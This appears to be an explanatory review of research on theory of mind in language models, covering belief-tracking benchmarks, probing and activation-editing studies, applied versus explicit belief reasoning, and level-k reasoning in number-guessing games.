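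However, their program also recorded what each character had seen and heard, and keeping track of that is arguably part of theory of mind. They inspected 40 of the remaining errors and attributed 13 to a faulty record and 27 to faulty reasoning about beliefs or goals. In one of the 27, Karen looks into a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. The record was correct, but GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for the chips.

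## Do models keep internal records of what characters believe?

*OmniToM* (2026) points out that a right answer doesn't show that a model has tracked what each character believes. The attention-blocking experiments on HopToM showed which paragraph some answers came from, but not whether the model had stored any character's beliefs. Other researchers have looked for stored beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

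### Reading an activation and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. Suppose a model reads a thousand stories, and in half of them Ben thinks the cake is in the tin. The probe learns how much weight to give each number in order to tell the two halves apart:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain information about Ben's belief. But the model may not use that information, just as the noise of an engine can reveal a car's speed without affecting it.

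In an intervention, researchers change the model's activations and see how its answer changes. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an early example by Belinda Li and colleagues. They trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a beaker was full or empty, then edited the activations. When they edited them to represent a beaker as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because the edit changed what the model did. But a strong edit can also change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, so researchers compare it with random edits and check that the answer changes in the predicted way.

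### Noor and the oat milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from the BigToM test. In one, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows each version. The researchers recorded the activations of all of Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

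Probes trained on many of the attention heads accurately predicted the truth. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but they reached more than 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers.

These heads probably hold more than two separate facts, what is in the pitcher and whether Noor was watching. Noor believes the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. A linear probe given only those two facts could be right in at most three of the four combinations, or 75% of cases. The probes may beat 75% by only a small margin, though, and the best of about a thousand heads will look somewhat better than it really is.

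The researchers then pushed the activations of the best heads in various directions while the models answered two-option questions. The table shows accuracy when the character saw the change, accuracy when the character missed it, and the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

| Model and direction of the push | Saw it | Missed it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no push | 95% | 33% | 31% |
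| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no push | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushing Mistral towards the character's belief alone did not help, even though a probe could read that belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts had masked the belief signal. Pushing Mistral in the combined direction nearly doubled the share of stories for which it got both versions right.

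DeepSeek's result is less impressive than its false-belief score suggests. The right answer differs between the two versions of each story, so a model that gets exactly one of them right has usually given the same answer to both. The figures in the table imply that this happened with DeepSeek in 46% of the stories without the push and 61% with it. The push seems to have made DeepSeek attribute more false beliefs without making it more sensitive to what the character saw. For Mistral, the same calculation gives a fall from 66% to 35%, which is consistent with the push having strengthened a record of the character's belief.

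Directions found using questions about beliefs also had some effect on other kinds of questions. They raised Mistral's false-belief score from 30% to 40% when it had to predict what a character would do, and from 22% to 38% when it had to infer a belief from an action. But its true-belief score on the belief-inference questions fell from 91% to 73%.

### Does the record survive a new prompt?

Small changes to a story can ruin a model's answers, and similar changes can damage the information inside the model. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models of different sizes and with different prompts. The probes read characters' beliefs more accurately in larger models and in models that were trained further after learning to predict text. Control tasks indicated that this wasn't merely because larger models give a probe more numbers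 to work with.

But even changes to the prompt that left its meaning intact could make the beliefs harder to read. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), found that changes that should have helped could also have this effect. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' representation of the facts was fairly stable, but their representation of what other people believed was fragile. Models may therefore get some altered stories wrong because they never formed a usable record of the belief, rather than because they failed to use one. Bortoletto and colleagues also improved the models' answers by editing the models' activations, and one of their methods required no probe.

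### How a model retrieves the right drink

Probes show where a model holds information, but not how the model combines it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person has no belief about it.

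The model relies on a mechanism the researchers call a lookback. It places copies of the same label in two locations, one beside the information it may need later and the other at the later token that needs it. An attention head then compares tokens. The attention that a later token *t* pays to an earlier token *s* is proportional to

exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

where qₜ is a list of numbers computed from the later token, kₛ is one computed from the earlier token, and d is the length of the lists. When the labels match, the product is large, and the head copies the stored information forward.

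The labels in these stories record order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container, and beer is the first drink. The table shows how the model uses the labels to answer a question about Carla's cup.

| Layers | What the activations contain |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The words for the characters and containers carry the labels "first" or "second" |
| 33–38 | The word "coffee" carries the labels for Carla and the cup, along with its own label, "second drink" |
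| By 34 | The labels for the character and container in the question have reached the final token |
| 34–52 | Matching those labels has brought "second drink" to the final token |
| 52–56 | Matching "second drink" brings back the word "coffee" |

The best evidence for these steps comes from copying activations between two stories. In the original, the right answer is "coffee". The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and the right answer is "tea". When the researchers copied the final token's activations from the second story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. The copied activations must have held something like "first drink", which the model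 then looked up in the story it was reading. An edit that only forced an answer would be unlikely to produce "beer".

Other stories add a sentence about who can see whom. If Bob can't observe Carla, the right answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown". If he can, it is "coffee". Prakash and colleagues took a story in which Bob couldn't observe Carla and replaced the activations of that sentence with those from a version in which he could. Between layers 10 and 23, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, they had to replace the activations of the question and answer instead. Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did, as expected if the model were matching a label in the sentence with a copy later in the text. The researchers think the match retrieves Carla's label, which would let the model find what she did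 and add it to what Bob knows, but this is less certain.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct gave similar results. But these experiments used only stories that the models had answered correctly, and the prompt contained the rule that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. The stories also contain no false beliefs because nobody changes a drink after pouring it, so the right answer is always the real contents or "unknown".

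BigToM does contain false beliefs, and the researchers found signs of the same steps when Llama-3-70B processed its stories. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the same edits. The information also occupied different parts of the activations than it did for the stories about drinks.

### Anna's blue cup

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested false beliefs directly in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Their texts state, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about what is true. The researchers searched for small parts of the activations that controlled the answer in models from three families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

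One part, the "value slot", holds a colour. It was located using questions about Anna's belief, but copying it from another text changed answers about the real colour 87–95% as much as it changed answers about her belief. The slot therefore doesn't mark the colour as a belief. Yet in one of the models, a probe on the colour word identified with 100% accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. The intervention indicates that the slot doesn't select between belief and fact, though a researcher with only the probe might have concluded that the model separates them at that word.

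Whether the model gives the colour Anna believes or the real one depends on another part of the activations, at the end of the question, which the researchers call a "router". When they copied the router from a text about a different object in a different colour, the model switched between Anna's colour and the real one every time and never gave the colour from the other text. Removing the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

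The same slot also holds beliefs the model has to infer. In one set of texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol sees changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases.

Steele and colleagues also studied second-order questions, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used the same value slot for these as for first-order questions. In Qwen2.5-14B, a separate router selected the nested belief. Such a model may store a colour and use a different router for each order, rather than build a record of Ben's mind inside a record of Anna's. Each of these findings comes from a single model, and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for third- or fourth-order questions.

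### Damaging a few parameters

If a model had a part devoted to theory of mind, damaging that part should worsen its answers about beliefs without affecting its other abilities. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in 15 models with public weights. They estimated how much each parameter affected performance on false-belief stories and matching controls, and selected the most influential parameters. They then excluded those that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, and replaced each of the rest with the average value of its neighbours in the same block of weights.

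This changed only about one parameter in 100,000, but Llama-3-8B's average score on Kosinski's tasks fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 66.9% to 43.4%. Wu and colleagues report that random changes had no such effect. The models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on a general knowledge test. The researchers traced the problem to the way these models encode the position of each token, so the damage would make any story harder for them to process.

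The effect on false beliefs wasn't consistent either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on false-belief stories about contents rose from 87.5% to 96%, while its scores on three kinds of control fell. The researchers tried up to 25 levels of damage for each model and reported the one that hurt its theory-of-mind score most, which exaggerates the typical effect. Jamba, which encodes position differently, did slightly better after the damage. The experiment shows that performance on the tests depends on some very sensitive general machinery, but it doesn't locate a part that specialises in reasoning about minds.

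### A belief or a fact with a name on it?

A model could store "Bob, bottle, beer" without representing a belief. In the simplest stories about drinks, Bob believes the bottle contains whatever he put in it. Earlier research had found similar labels in models tracking objects, with no beliefs involved.

The stories in which one character watches another provide better evidence. The model's answer about Bob's belief depends on whether he could see Carla, even though he never touches the cup. A tag that recorded only who did what couldn't produce this difference. But the text explicitly states that Bob can observe her. Jung and colleagues found that models had the most trouble inferring what a character believed from what that character perceived, and here the prompt supplies the rule for that inference.

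Steele and colleagues mention four criteria that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for deciding when an internal state counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The criteria concern a model's own beliefs, but they also suggest how to assess its record of someone else's. The interventions provide good evidence of use, at least in simple stories. Uniformity looks doubtful, because the information moved to different parts of the activations when the stories changed, and neutral rewording could make it harder to read. Coherence has hardly been tested. If a model has recorded that Noor thinks the pitcher holds oat milk, the same record should lead it to predict that she will serve the milk to a customer who asked for oat, and that she will be surprised when the customer complains. The modest transfer from beliefs to actions in Mistral is limited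 evidence of such coherence.

The same mechanism may also handle things other than beliefs. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report the same combination of slot and router for what is true in a painting, in a story or at another time, so a model may process "Anna thinks the cup is blue" and "in the painting the cup is blue" in much the same way. This alone wouldn't rule out a record of belief, since a general system for keeping versions of the world apart could be a sensible way to handle beliefs, whether or not people use one. But to count as a record of a belief, it would have to follow rules that don't apply to paintings, such as changing when Anna looks at the cup.

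All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and from short stories with very few characters. Prakash and colleagues also tested three models on stories with a third character, container and drink. None of the models could answer reliably when the story also said who could see whom, so the researchers could trace only the simpler version. The experiments also don't cover extended thinking, in which a model may keep much of its record in the text it writes. Editing the activations at the final token would miss that part of the record.

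## Do models act on the mental states they can name?

A model that holds information about Ben's belief may still fail to use it. Many test questions mention the belief directly, as in "Where does Ben think the cake is?" Psychologists call the ability to answer such questions explicit theory of mind, while applied theory of mind is the ability to use the belief for something else. For example, someone who knows that Ben thinks the cake is in the tin could predict that he will open the tin, judge that he wasn't lying when he sent Carol there, tell him the cake has been moved, or keep him out of the kitchen so that he doesn't find out. None of these tasks mentions a belief, so whoever does them has to notice that Ben's belief matters.

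### Mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests both abilities on the same two-sentence stories. The first sentence states a hidden fact, and the second describes someone who has no way of knowing it. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories avoid words such as "see" and "believe", so the reader has to realise that Mary can't see into a closed can.

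Each story comes with three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable? The right answers are that she isn't aware, she will pay, and paying was reasonable.

Language models wrote 3,600 stories about ten kinds of situation, including second-hand sales, locked phones and unseen misconduct. The researchers kept 1,147 of them. For each of these, three people all agreed that the character was unlikely to notice the hidden fact, and that one of the two actions suited someone who was aware of it and the other suited someone who wasn't. A later version of the paper reports results for 21 models, up to GPT-5, and the table shows seven of them. Random guessing would be right half the time on each question.

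| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Scores as low as 10% or 15% can't come from guessing. GPT-4o called the character's action unreasonable in about 85% of the stories, as if the character knew everything the model had read. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, although he would more likely offer to help. When told to think step by step, it started from the snake, reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first, and gave the same answer.

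A model can reason at length without considering what Mary knows. The two best models overall, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, reason before they answer, but so do o1 and GPT-5, which did much worse. Raising o1's reasoning effort to high increased its behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%.

The awareness scores are less impressive than they look because the right answer is "no" in every story. A model that tends to answer "no" would score well without working out what anyone knows. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. True-belief controls, such as a matching story in which Mary opens the can first, would have exposed this bias, but Gu and colleagues deliberately left them out. Some of the drop from awareness to behaviour may therefore reflect how easy the awareness question is.

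The judgement question has a different weakness, because somebody might take "Was that reasonable?" to mean "Is it a good idea to buy mouldy crisps?" Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and none scored above 30%. They also gave 50 of the stories to people, whose accuracy fell much less than the models' from the awareness question to the judgement question, so most people seem to understand it as intended. However, the researchers had already discarded stories on which people disagreed about the character's behaviour, which would have raised the human score on the judgement question.

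### What a reminder repairs

Gu and colleagues then gave three models four kinds of help. The first was a general instruction to think step by step. The second was a more specific instruction that also asked them to consider what each person is and isn't aware of. The third was the model's own answer to the awareness question, included in the prompt. The fourth, shown in the last column, combined that answer with the specific instruction.

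| Model and question | No help | Step by step | Step by step, considering awareness | Own awareness answer | Specific instruction and own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5% | 62.8% | 87.4% | 82.8% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, behaviour | 58.2% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0% | 77.2% | 92.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3% | 39.2% | 86.7% | 42.2% | 94.7% |
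| Llama-3.1-405B, judgement | 10.0% | 35.2% | 79.9% | 25.8% | 90.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9% | 39.4% | 77.8% | 84.1% | 96.5% |

The most informative result is that including the models' own answers in the prompt raised behaviour scores by about 30 points, even though those answers contained nothing the models couldn't work out. The models could evidently predict what an unaware person would do, but often didn't treat Mary as unaware until the prompt mentioned it.

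All the specific help, though, pushes models toward the same kind of answer, which is always right in these stories. On the paraphrased ToMi stories, more reasoning made o3-mini better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. The experiment can't rule out that the help would similarly make models do worse if Mary had looked inside the can.

Saxena and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap. A model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or it may have that reasoning but not use it under ordinary prompting. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement. These scores average 51.5%, which looks like guessing and hides the large difference between awareness and the other two.

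A reminder raised the model's behaviour score to 63.2%. The score reached 69.7% when Saxena and colleagues combined the reminder with training a small set of added weights on one answered question before each test question. Putting one answered question in the prompt, with no training, raised the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered the judgement score to 14.0%.

They conclude that models could have avoided part of the failure with suitable help, and leave open whether the remaining errors reflect a missing ability. They measured the gap as

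gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

The gap between scores on explicit and applied questions ranged from 21 to 72 points across the three models on SimpleToM. It was never above 8.5 points on OpenToM, where one model did slightly better on the applied questions. But OpenToM's explicit questions concerned characters' attitudes, while its applied questions concerned beliefs that took several steps to infer, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't show whether a model can use a belief it has just named.

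Even SimpleToM's figures depend on how researchers run the test. Gu and colleagues reported 54.6% on judgement for Llama-3.1-8B, more than twice the figure Saxena and colleagues obtained for the same model. Differences in prompts or scoring might explain this.

### Who knows about Linda's dog?

People also use their knowledge of what others know when they talk. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models keep track of who knows what in 256 conversations that people leave and rejoin. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, Linda tells the others that she has a golden retriever, and Kailey comes back. A considerate friend wouldn't then mention "the retriever" to Kailey without explaining.

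The researchers asked six kinds of question about each such piece of information. In the first two, the model had to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is, once in free text and once by choosing between two options. In the next two, it had to list everyone who could name the breed, or everyone who knew that the dog was a golden retriever. The last two replaced each list with a yes-or-no question about each person. To answer all six consistently, a model only needs to remember that Kailey missed that part of the conversation.

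GPT-4 correctly answered every question about a piece of information, excluding the free-text one, in 26.6% of cases. This was the best result for a model without special training, and GPT-4 achieved it in June 2023 when told to think step by step. When the researchers tested GPT-4 again in October, it scored 14.8%. People scored 87.5%. These models are now old, and Lei and colleagues found that newer ones do much better on the questions about beliefs.

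The comparison also favours people. The human participants, graduate students in computer science, answered 32 sets of questions. They didn't have to answer the yes-or-no questions because their lists already contained that information. The models had to give about eight more answers per set, so they had more chances to make a mistake.

A trained model provides better evidence about what a single type of question can show. The researchers trained Flan-T5-XL, a fairly small Google model, on some of FANToM's topics and tested it on others. It reached about human level on individual question types, but answered every question in a set correctly only 53.7% of the time, because it had not learned to make its answers agree. On a test that used only one of these question types, it would have scored about as well as a person.

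When models made mistakes on the lists, they more often included someone who had been absent than left out someone who had been present. They made a similar error in free text, where some models that were better at stating facts from the conversation were worse at saying what Kailey thought, because they repeated the fact she had missed. Kim and colleagues marked these answers with a program that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. An answer counted as right if it was closer to "Kailey does not know the breed" than to "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever". They also measured how many words the answer shared with the correct one, because a string of names could sometimes pass the first check.

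### What Alex used to think

A belief that someone no longer holds can still explain what they did. Suppose Alex tries to book a table for the same evening, and the manager tells him that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. Explaining why he left it so late requires knowing what he believed before the manager spoke.

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, used Llama-3-70B to play both speakers in conversations like this one. Before each line, the model wrote a thought that the other speaker couldn't see, and the researchers had planned when a belief would change. They then gave six models 5,794 four-option questions about the conversations. Most of the six were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available in 2026.

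On average, the models correctly identified when a belief had changed 67.5% of the time and what the new belief was 63.9% of the time. They identified the old belief only 27.7% of the time, and guessing would get 25%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1% on old beliefs, so it must have favored particular wrong answers. The new belief is a likely candidate, since it is among the options in the researchers' example.

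Nguyen and colleagues compare this to human memory, in which recent information can interfere with older information. But the models could still read the whole conversation, so they hadn't forgotten Alex's earlier lines as a person might. The researchers also conclude that the problem isn't mainly one of size, because the largest models had it too. Size still seems to have helped, since the two best models on old beliefs, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large, scored about 40%, compared with 12% and 16% for the two smallest Llama models, though a wide gap remained.

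The experiment had no human participants, and language models checked the questions. Only 340 questions concerned earlier beliefs. People might also find these questions hard if the conversations often left the earlier belief unclear.

Saxena and colleagues found a different problem using DynToM, a test in which characters' mental states change from scene to scene. They gave each model a table of the characters' correct mental states, so it didn't have to infer them. Qwen-2.5-7B still got only 42.2% of the questions right, Llama-3.1-8B got 22.0% and GPT-oss-20B got 14.5%, with seven or eight options per question. For these small models, being given the correct mental states was not enough to answer questions about how those states were related or had changed.

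### Bringing a belief about

Predicting what someone will do is also different from responding well to it. Matthew Riemer and colleagues draw this distinction in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024). If Ben always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors, his opponent should always choose paper. A model might predict "rock" correctly in every round, and so get full marks on a test of prediction alone, but still choose scissors.

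Planning also requires the player to start with the belief they want someone to have and find a way to produce it. In MindGames, a 2025 test by Jared Moore and colleagues, the player must decide which facts to reveal in a chat to change the other person's choice.

In June 2026, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested models through actions rather than conversation, using an adapted version of the ExploreToM program that Sclar and colleagues had built. The model receives a list of goals and has to make them all true, instead of reading a story and answering questions. For example, Olivia should end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, when it is really in reception. The model can move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception without her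 seeing.

The researchers wrote 120 sets of goals and used each set in five settings, including a hotel and a military base. The goals included beliefs up to order two. For every set, they also generated a story in which the goals came true and asked a question about each goal. To pass, a model had to achieve all the goals in a set or, in the story version, answer all the questions correctly.

The table shows how often each model passed. The true-belief figures are back-calculated from the variances and differences that Slater and colleagues published.

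| | False belief, answering questions | False belief, acting | True belief, acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% | 88.1% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% | 89.4% |

The four stronger models rank in opposite orders on answering questions and on acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions and worst at acting, while GPT-5 did the reverse. The differences on the questions are small, so the exact reversal may be a coincidence. Even so, one model succeeded at acting more than twice as often as another, although their question scores alone would have suggested that all four would act about equally well.

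For GPT-5, answers to the questions also didn't predict success on individual tasks. The model failed to produce the desired beliefs in 20% of the false-belief tasks overall, and in 27% of those where it got a question wrong. In 74 of the 440 tasks, it succeeded at acting but failed the matching questions. The link was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed 53% of the acting tasks overall and 69% of those where it failed the questions. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differed, but they suggest it may have had more training in carrying out tasks.

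Producing true beliefs seems to require little planning about minds. The two Haiku models did it about as often as people, but they almost never managed to produce a false belief. All the characters and objects start in the same room, and each character sees everything that happens in the room they are in. A model can therefore often succeed by moving characters and objects to where the goals require them to be. To create a false belief, it also has to control who sees what.

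A model may also be able to create false beliefs with a shortcut, such as showing Olivia the laptop, sending her away and then moving it. This works whether or not the model represents what Olivia thinks. It is less reliable when a task combines several goals, because moving one person can interfere with what another needs to see. GPT-5's success rate did fall as the researchers added goals. On the false-belief tasks, second-order goals were about as hard as first-order ones for both people and the newer models, so here too an extra layer didn't necessarily add difficulty.

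The characters in this test always go where they are told, never guess and never wonder why someone is moving them. The test also gives no reasons for the goals. GPT-5's score shows that it could arrange what these simple characters saw, but dealing with people who can become suspicious would require more.

Slater and colleagues also conclude that the setting affected the models more than it affected people. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate in a given setting typically differed from its average by about 4 percentage points. With only 88 of these tasks per setting, chance alone could produce differences of that size.

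### When people know but don't use it

The 40 people in that experiment had advantages that the models lacked. They could drag characters and objects around a picture of the rooms, and they had to pass two practice tasks first, with up to five attempts at each. The researchers added the picture because people in a pilot study had done unexpectedly badly with a text version like the one the models used. They suspected that the unfamiliar format caused the poor results, since adults already know that Olivia can't see into a room she has left.

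People can also fail to use someone's perspective even when the format is simple. Gu and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Ian Apperly, who distinguishes between inferring what somebody knows, storing it and using it. In one laboratory task, participants follow instructions from a "director" who can't see some of the objects that they can see. Adults often mistakenly choose objects that are hidden from the director. Saxena and colleagues mention clinical groups who can correctly identify other people's beliefs but have trouble using them to predict behaviour.

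An adult who reaches for the hidden object would presumably still say, if asked, that the director can't see it. Likewise, GPT-4o could make its mistake about Emily's neighbour and still answer correctly when asked what the neighbour knows. Psychologists use separate tasks to find such lapses in people, and it makes sense to do the same for models.

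## Does following more levels help in dealing with people?

The evidence that people who can follow many layers of belief are good at dealing with others comes mostly from correlations. If the ability does make someone good at dealing with people, GPT-4's score at the highest level of the test by Street and colleagues would be a sign of superior social intelligence.

### People with high scores

Wilson and colleagues list earlier findings about people who do well on the Imposing Memory Task and similar tests. Three studies published between 2007 and 2011 linked higher scores to larger social networks. In one of them, Lewis and colleagues also found that high scorers had more grey matter in brain areas associated with social ability. Other researchers reported that high scorers were more cooperative and had weaker psychopathic traits.

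The scores therefore seem to reflect something that matters in social life, but Wilson and colleagues warn that it may not be the number of levels a person can follow, because people can answer many of the questions by following only part of the chain. A good memory for stories and skill with language could raise people's scores and also help them make friends. Having many friends could itself raise scores, because it gives people more practice at keeping track of complicated relationships.

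A better study would test whether scores at orders four and five still predict the size of a person's social network after controlling for memory, language and scores at lower orders. It would also need questions that people can't answer by following only part of the chain of mental states. The revised stories by Wilson and colleagues come close, but most unaided adults did so badly on them that the scores would barely distinguish one person from another.

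### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Games offer a more direct test, because a player earns more by predicting the others correctly. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes a 1936 passage in which the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors to newspaper readers competing to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, with a prize for whoever comes closest to the average choice. A competitor should pick the faces she expects others to expect most people to choose, rather than her own favourites or the faces she thinks most people like. Keynes believed that some investors reasoned through even more levels.

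Economists later turned this into a game with numbers. Everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the player closest to two-thirds of the average. In the theory of level-k reasoning, a level-0 player ignores the others and picks at random, which gives an average of 50. Every other player assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below and chooses the best reply. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two-thirds of it, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to guess 33.3, and so guesses 22.2. In general, a player at level k guesses

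50 × (2/3)ᵏ

If players continue this reasoning without limit, they all choose 0. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Each of these levels is one higher than the matching order in story questions. A level-1 player has to predict what others will do, but doesn't attribute any belief to them. A level-2 player assumes that others expect an average of 50, which is a belief of order one, and a level-3 player needs a belief of order two.

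*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1995 experiment by Rosemarie Nagel in which students guessed 36.73 on average. The target was two-thirds of that, or about 24.5. The table shows how far from the target an extra player would have been, ignoring the small effect of their own guess on the average.

| Level | Guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (on average) | 25.5 |
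| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 24.5 |

In Nagel's guessing game, a level-2 player would have come closest to the winning number. A level-3 player would have done slightly worse than a level-1 player, and someone who chose the equilibrium would have missed by almost as much as someone who guessed 50. A player does best by reasoning one level deeper than the opponents, and most of Nagel's students reasoned through few levels.

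Wilson and colleagues cite work by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, among others, as evidence that people usually reason one or two steps ahead in games where they must predict other players' choices. Groups have averaged four or five steps only in exceptional cases, when researchers selected people for their analytic skill or offered them large rewards. Camerer, Ho and Chong also proposed a more realistic theory, in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels.

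The ability to reason deeply can still be useful, since a player who can go five steps can also stop after two. The player loses only by going further than the opponents' behaviour justifies.

### How deeply do models reason in these games?

Alekseenko and colleagues had five language models play the guessing game against groups described in the prompt, and collected 50 answers from each model for each group. Against students like Nagel's, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers call the models more sophisticated than people because the models guessed lower. But GPT-4o mini's average was close to the winning number, while Llama's was far too low.

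The models also adjusted to their opponents. The table compares games against first-year students with games against people at academic conferences, who know more about such problems. The results for human players come from an earlier experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Nagel.

| | Against students | Against conference audiences |
|---|---|---|
| People's average guess | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Two-thirds of that average | 19.5 | 12.7 |
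| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 0.7 |

All five models correctly guessed lower against the conference audiences. Claude Sonnet 4 was closest to the target in both games, while Llama overestimated both groups. However, the prompt described each model as having the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so some may have tried to imitate a student instead of trying to win. Paraphrasing the instructions for the game against Nagel's students also raised GPT-4o mini's average guess from 22.2 to 33.5, or from about level 2 to level 1.

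Kyung-Hoon Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, told 28 models that they were playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Twenty-one of them guessed lower against AI models. These models typically guessed 0 against AI models and about 20 against humans, which would have been a good choice against either group of students. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the other seven, usually guessed 0 against everybody. A guess of 0 counts as the deepest possible reasoning by the usual measure, but it would lose against almost any group of people.

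However, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* includes a report of agents that reasoned only at levels 0 to 1, below the usual human results. In a paid experiment described in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people, mainly the strong reasoners, chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. A model's best guess therefore depends partly on whether its opponents know they are playing against a model.

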